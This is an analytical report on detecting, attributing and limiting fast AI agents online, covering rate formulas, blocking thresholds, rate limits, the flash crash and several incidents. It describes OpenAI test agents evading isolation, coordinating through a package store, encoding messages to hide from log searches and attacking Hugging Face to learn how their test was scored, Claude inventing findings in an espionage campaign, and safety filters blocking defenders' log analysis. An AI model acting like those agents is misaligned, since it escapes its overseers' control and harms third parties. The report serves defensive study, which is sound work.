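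Suppose an account on a code-sharing site has been active at every hour of the day for three weeks. Its requests come from a company that rents out servers, and its profile names no owner. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an investigator of a human attack asks "who?", while here the question is "what?". They list misalignment, a human intruder, normal operation in unusual conditions, and a performance staged for commercial reasons. For this account, the possibilities are roughly these:

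| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | It fails when pages change unexpectedly, and contacts no model company | The site and the server company |
| Several people sharing an account | Writing style changes at regular shift times | The site |
| Agent with an attentive operator | The customer replies and can pause it on request | The server company |
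| Forgotten agent | The customer is surprised but can stop it | The server company |
| An AI company's test agents exceeding their remit | Its phrases match those on other sites, and all the accounts stop together | Other sites and the AI company |
| Criminal using stolen access | The paying customer knows nothing about it, and a person collects the proceeds | Server, model and payment companies |
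| Staged "rogue" agent | Someone prompts its dramatic posts and gains from the publicity | The model company |
| Agent with no operator | Nobody can stop it, and it resumes elsewhere with resources it obtained itself | Server, model and payment companies |

The round-the-clock activity and the rented servers fit all eight rows. Many legitimate programs run on rented servers. The wiki agents had an operator, and they also used addresses at Amazon's cloud business and DigitalOcean, which both rent out servers.

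The site can begin with easy checks, such as changing a page and searching for the account's phrases elsewhere. The server company can then ask its customer to pause the account at a particular time. If the account stops then, somebody controls it. If nobody answers, the company can close the server. A script or a forgotten agent will normally not come back, so an account that soon reappears with another server company is much more suspicious.

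Suppose, to use invented figures, that a million accounts run day and night on rented servers, and ten of them have no operator. The server companies write to every customer and shut down the servers of those who don't reply. This removes the ten uncontrolled agents and about 50,000 ordinary accounts, or 5% of them. If one in a thousand of those 50,000 reappears elsewhere, and all ten uncontrolled agents do too, 60 accounts come back. Each of these has a 17% chance of having no operator, up from one in 100,000 at the start. Most of the other 50 probably belong to people who have reasons to hide, such as fraudsters.

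To separate those last two groups, an investigator would have to find out whether a person still gives instructions or takes the money. The model company might have records of the instructions, and a payment company might be able to trace the money to someone's bank account. If the agent runs a downloaded model on a server it has broken into, there may be no such records, and the server's owner may be the only person who can find the agent.

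## Why fast agents strain oversight and response

Tracing an agent to its operator can take months, as it did with the agents on the German wiki. An agent that acts once every two seconds performs 43,200 actions a day, so a website owner may have to respond long before learning who runs it, or even whether it is an agent.

The argument for letting software respond has four steps:

1. Agents act faster than people can review their actions.
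2. An agent can do serious harm before a person stops it.
3. The right response depends on whether the actor is a person, a scripted bot or an agent.
4. Software must therefore classify actors, and carry out some responses, without waiting for a person.

The conclusion holds only if the software's mistakes do less harm than a person's delay. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) gives an example where they probably would. If criminals take control of a car travelling at high speed, its defences may have to respond within seconds, and the attackers may already have cut its link to the people who monitor it. A website's staff usually have more time and can usually still reach the site.

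### Actions before a stop

The number of actions an agent completes before someone stops it is

action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce).

Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds. An alarm goes off after five minutes, the person on call takes eight minutes to work out what it means and decide what to do, and cancelling the agent's access takes another two. The total delay is 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, so the agent takes 450 actions before it loses access. A thousand agents working at the same rate would take 450,000 in that time.

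Faster detection alone has limited benefit. Even if the alarm went off instantly, the other two delays would still total ten minutes, enough time for an agent to take 300 actions.

Delay matters more when the number of agents is growing. If the number starts at one and doubles every three minutes, the agents together take about 4,000 actions in 15 minutes. Halving the delay to 7.5 minutes would reduce that to about 600, a cut of 85%, compared with a cut of only half if the number of agents were constant.

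A single agent is often slower than a script, because a language model usually needs seconds to choose each step. A script that sends 100 requests a second makes 90,000 in 15 minutes, the same total as 200 agents that each make one request every two seconds. Agents get much of their speed from working continuously and in large numbers. A person who acts every ten seconds for eight hours completes 2,880 actions. An agent working at the same pace all day completes 8,640, and its operator can run a thousand copies.

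The formula counts every action equally, whether the agent reads a page or deletes a database. It measures how many actions an agent can take before it is stopped, but the harm depends on what those actions are.

### Do people have to review every action?

A reviewer who needs ten seconds per action can check six actions a minute, while the agent in the example takes 30 actions a minute. Checking every action by a thousand such agents would require 5,000 reviewers.

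One objection is that people don't need to check everything an agent does. A manager signs a contract without watching an employee type it. An espionage campaign in September 2025 suggests that a few checks can be enough to direct very fast agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and the group broke into a handful of them.

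At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the human worked only about 3–6% as long as Claude but still made the main decisions.

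Such checks work because the agent waits for an answer. The attackers could make their agents wait, but the organisations under attack could not. So the first step of the argument is stronger for an outsider who has to respond to an agent than for the operator who set it up.

Even an agent's operator may approve a false report. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A company that approves its agent's work based on the agent's own summaries has the same problem, and checking the work takes longer than reading a summary.

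Anthropic argues that the campaign's pace proves an autonomous model was at work. A script can be just as fast, but Anthropic also had better evidence in its own model's records. The targets did not have those records and received only the resulting traffic.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. The crash involved no language models, so the case concerns fast software in general.

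At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs were rapidly trading the same contracts with each other, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price fell by more than 5%.

One second later, an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. People could hardly have agreed on a pause that quickly, so this is good evidence that harm can happen faster than people can decide how to respond, and that a simple automatic stop can help.

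But automatic responses also made part of the crash worse, because a safety rule that works for one company may do damage when hundreds apply it at once. As prices fell, many trading firms' systems automatically stopped trading so that staff could assess the risk. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they removed many of the buyers from the market for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from what the shares had been worth shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

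### From first alarm to response at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, took days rather than minutes. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

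Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents stopped their current work and joined in. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

The attack's average pace was surprisingly modest. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or one every 22 seconds. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives 7,677 actions for the busiest day, 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. Even at that day's average pace, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action and never took a break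 could just have kept up.

Investigators had difficulty knowing which actions to read because the attack was spread through the ordinary records of a busy platform and the agents had encoded much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encoding. Hugging Face's team says agents create extra work for defenders because they test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence to interpret (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, in Willison, 2026).

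The dates reveal where the time went:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious scanning. Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package store and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's machines |
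| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the attackers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins to contain them |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped, though they find one more version running on 29 July |

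OpenAI's alarm worked in June, but the delay came in deciding how to respond. Responders had correctly identified the activity as part of a test, which may have reassured them. Stopping that test might not have prevented the July attack, in which different agents used a new weakness. But OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Similarly, noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, but the company didn't connect them or rate them as serious enough while the attack was running. Much of the attack also took place over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face describes changing its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

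At the average rate for 11 July, the attackers would have taken about 80 actions in 15 minutes, compared with about 4,200 in 13 hours, so cutting the delay could have made a large difference. Hugging Face's change only alerts a person sooner, so the case supports faster human decisions at least as strongly as automatic ones.

Nobody has established whether automatic blocking would have stopped the attack, and METR's inquiry excluded safeguards. OpenAI has since tried a system in which a second model reviews risky commands before an agent can run them. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system would have flagged harmless ones, and the experiments used an attack the company already understood.

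Enforcement is also harder against agents that share what they learn. Agents had posted stolen passwords and working methods to the message board, so the others could continue if one was stopped. On 20 July OpenAI had to disable 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts they had created.

### A deleted environment at Amazon

The *Financial Times* first reported in February 2026 that a coding agent, Kiro, had deleted an environment and caused a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. Bollinger and colleagues repeat the story, but Amazon disputes it.

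Amazon attributes the interruption to a user who misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

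The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't give its length or say whether Kiro deleted anything. The agent may have chosen the deletion, and overly broad permissions may have allowed it.

On either account, this incident is a weak example of the problem of speed, because deleting an environment can take a single command and an alarm one second later would be too late. Most of the 13 hours would have gone on repairing the damage. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so that a person checks the action before it happens. When an action is hard to undo, such a check is more useful than a fast response, and it works equally well on a slow agent, a script or a human engineer.

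### When blocking is worth the mistakes

A simple rule can tell a website when to block without waiting for a person. Let *p* be the probability that a visitor is harmful, *H* the damage a harmful visitor would do before a person could review it, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless visitor, such as a lost sale and a complaint. Blocking costs less on average than waiting if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

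Kott describes the same trade-off for defensive programs, whose designers have to balance the risk of harming a friendly computer against the losses if the program does nothing.

Suppose each harmful action costs the site 50 cents. The agent that takes 450 actions in 15 minutes then does $225 of damage. If a wrong block costs $25, the site should block at any probability above 25/250, or 10%. Changing one number at a time gives very different thresholds:

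| Situation (invented figures) | Damage while waiting | Cost of a mistake | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the case in 15 minutes | $225 | $25 | 10% |
| A person reviews the case in one minute | $15 | $25 | 63% |
| The site pauses the visitor until the review | $225 | $2.50 | 1% |
| A block would interrupt an important job | $225 | $500 | 69% |

Faster human review makes automatic blocking harder to justify, because less damage can happen before a person steps in. A short pause needs much weaker evidence than a block, since a mistaken pause does little harm. The best automatic response will therefore often be one that a person can easily reverse.

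Real detectors can fall on either side of these thresholds. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on artificial records of coding agents, some of which included a harmful act such as stealing data. If 8.1% of runs were harmful, 60% of the alarms from a small language model judging each step would be right, compared with 9% of the alarms from a set of 847 fixed rules. With a threshold of 10%, a company should block on the model's alarm but not on the rules' alarm. If a block would interrupt an important job, the company should block on neither.

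These results depend heavily on the 8.1% figure. If only one run in 500 were harmful, about 3% of the model's alarms would be correct, and only the pause, of the four responses in the table, would still be worthwhile. Detectors should also be scored on when they warn, since the fixed rules caught 86% of harmful runs but timed their alarms no better than chance.

The *p* in the rule is the probability that a visitor is harmful, not the probability that it is an agent. In the imagined travel site example, 15% of the visitors the detector flagged as agents really were agents. That is above the 10% threshold, but if only one agent in 20 does any harm, a flagged visitor has less than a 1% chance of being a harmful agent, so blocking on the flag alone would be a mistake.

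An average can also hide how unevenly the harm from mistaken blocks is spread. Someone who navigates by keyboard may look automated on every site and be blocked repeatedly, while most customers never notice the system. The company that does the blocking may not be harmed at all. When Hugging Face's responders sent attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The responders had to run an openly available model on their own machines instead. The mistake did very little harm to the filters' owners, but it could have prolonged the emergency at Hugging Face.

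If a site always answers suspected bots with the same refusal, a bot's developer can keep trying variations until one gets through. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". Cloudflare plans to let sites choose randomly between blocking, challenging and admitting suspected bots. This should make a site's defences harder for attackers to work out, but wrongly blocked customers will also find it harder to explain what went wrong, because their next attempt may succeed.

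### Conduct or type?

The argument's third step, that the right response depends on the kind of actor, is the easiest to doubt. Lee and Elmore reject the old rule of thumb that bots are bad and humans are good, and recommend judging visitors by what they do. Someone who holds forty seats on a flight without paying keeps other travellers off it, whether they use a mouse, a script or an agent.

Conduct is also often easier to measure. The travel site can count the seats an account holds, but it has to infer from uncertain traces whether a language model chose them. Unlike a ban on agents, which rewards those that hide, a limit on held seats gives an honest agent no reason to pose as a person. The site can also apply the limit when a person and an agent take turns during a visit, without working out which of them was acting.

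The incidents mostly support this view. In 2010, the exchange paused trading for five seconds in response to falling prices, and the pause applied to every trader, human or automated. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, removed the intruders and replaced the stolen passwords, as it would have done after an attack by people. By the time it announced the break-in, it had contained the attack and concluded that agents were responsible, but it still didn't know which model they used.

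Even a correct classification can be unhelpful. The agents planted a small program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched and ran new commands every five seconds. Taken alone, that program was a script, but responding to it only as a script would have left the agents free to try something else.

The best argument for considering a visitor's type is that a site may recognize harmful conduct too late. The espionage group split its attacks into small technical tasks, and Anthropic found that each one appeared legitimate by itself. An agent that is about to delete a system may have behaved acceptably until then. If a site could tell that a visitor was capable of more than it had done so far, it could limit the visitor's permissions before anything went wrong.

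Type also helps to predict what happens after a block. A simple script will stop or repeat the same request, whereas an agent may look for another way in. The expected damage *H* is then higher for the agent, even if the two have behaved identically so far, and the defender should check other access points as well. Type can also affect which responses work, since an agent may follow a written instruction to wait in a queue, which most scripts cannot interpret.

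A defender of the conduct view can reply that a visitor who tries a new approach after every refusal is dangerous whether it is a person, an agent or an unusually thorough script. This seems right once the visitor has made a few attempts. Before that, knowing the visitor's type may help a site predict what the visitor will do, but only if the site has an accurate enough detector, and few do.

It therefore makes sense for defenders to decide whether to stop a visitor based on its conduct, and to consider its type when deciding what to do next. A mistake about type will then do less damage, because it can misdirect the follow-up but won't lock out someone who has done nothing wrong.

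Who is responsible for the visitor often matters more than either. To separate risk, which concerns a single action, from trust, which builds up over time, Lee and Elmore imagine someone repeatedly ringing a doorbell late at night, which is alarming until the resident recognises a best friend. The example is an odd one for judging behaviour, because the ringing is the same in both cases and only the resident's history with the caller differs. Knowing the operator was similarly valuable in July, because Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, while OpenAI could switch them off.

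Relying on trust puts new customers and small companies' agents at a disadvantage, because they have no history. A site that relies on it heavily will favour the agents of large companies it already knows.

### Limits that apply to everyone

A rate limit caps how many actions anyone may take in a given time, so it requires no classification. It lowers the action rate in the formula, which reduces the harm even if people respond no faster. If the travel site lets each account submit ten forms a minute, the agent that would have taken 450 actions in 15 minutes can take only 150. Hardly any human customer would notice, because few people can complete a booking form in six seconds.

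The limit is less effective against an attacker with many accounts. A thousand accounts could still take 150,000 actions, so the site would also have to make accounts hard to create in bulk. Counting actions by network address instead could miss attackers who spread their requests over hundreds of addresses. It could also restrict legitimate users, since a university may put thousands of students behind one address.

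Slow attacks can also pass unnoticed. The break-in at Hugging Face averaged fewer than six recorded actions a minute on its busiest day, so a limit of ten a minute might never have taken effect. A site can get more protection by setting separate limits for sensitive actions. Reading fifty pages in an hour is ordinary, unlike creating 22 administrator accounts. Requiring a second person's approval for more than one new administrator account a day would inconvenience almost nobody.

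The main objection to equal limits is that they affect visitors unequally. An agent comparing flights for a customer may need to search faster than a person would, so a limit designed around people makes it much less useful. Equal limits can also hurt a blind customer whose software sends requests in bursts. Lee and Elmore describe a planned system that would queue legitimate bots, such as shopping agents, instead of refusing them. The site would have to classify visitors again to decide who belongs in the queue, but a person queued by mistake would lose a few seconds rather than the booking.
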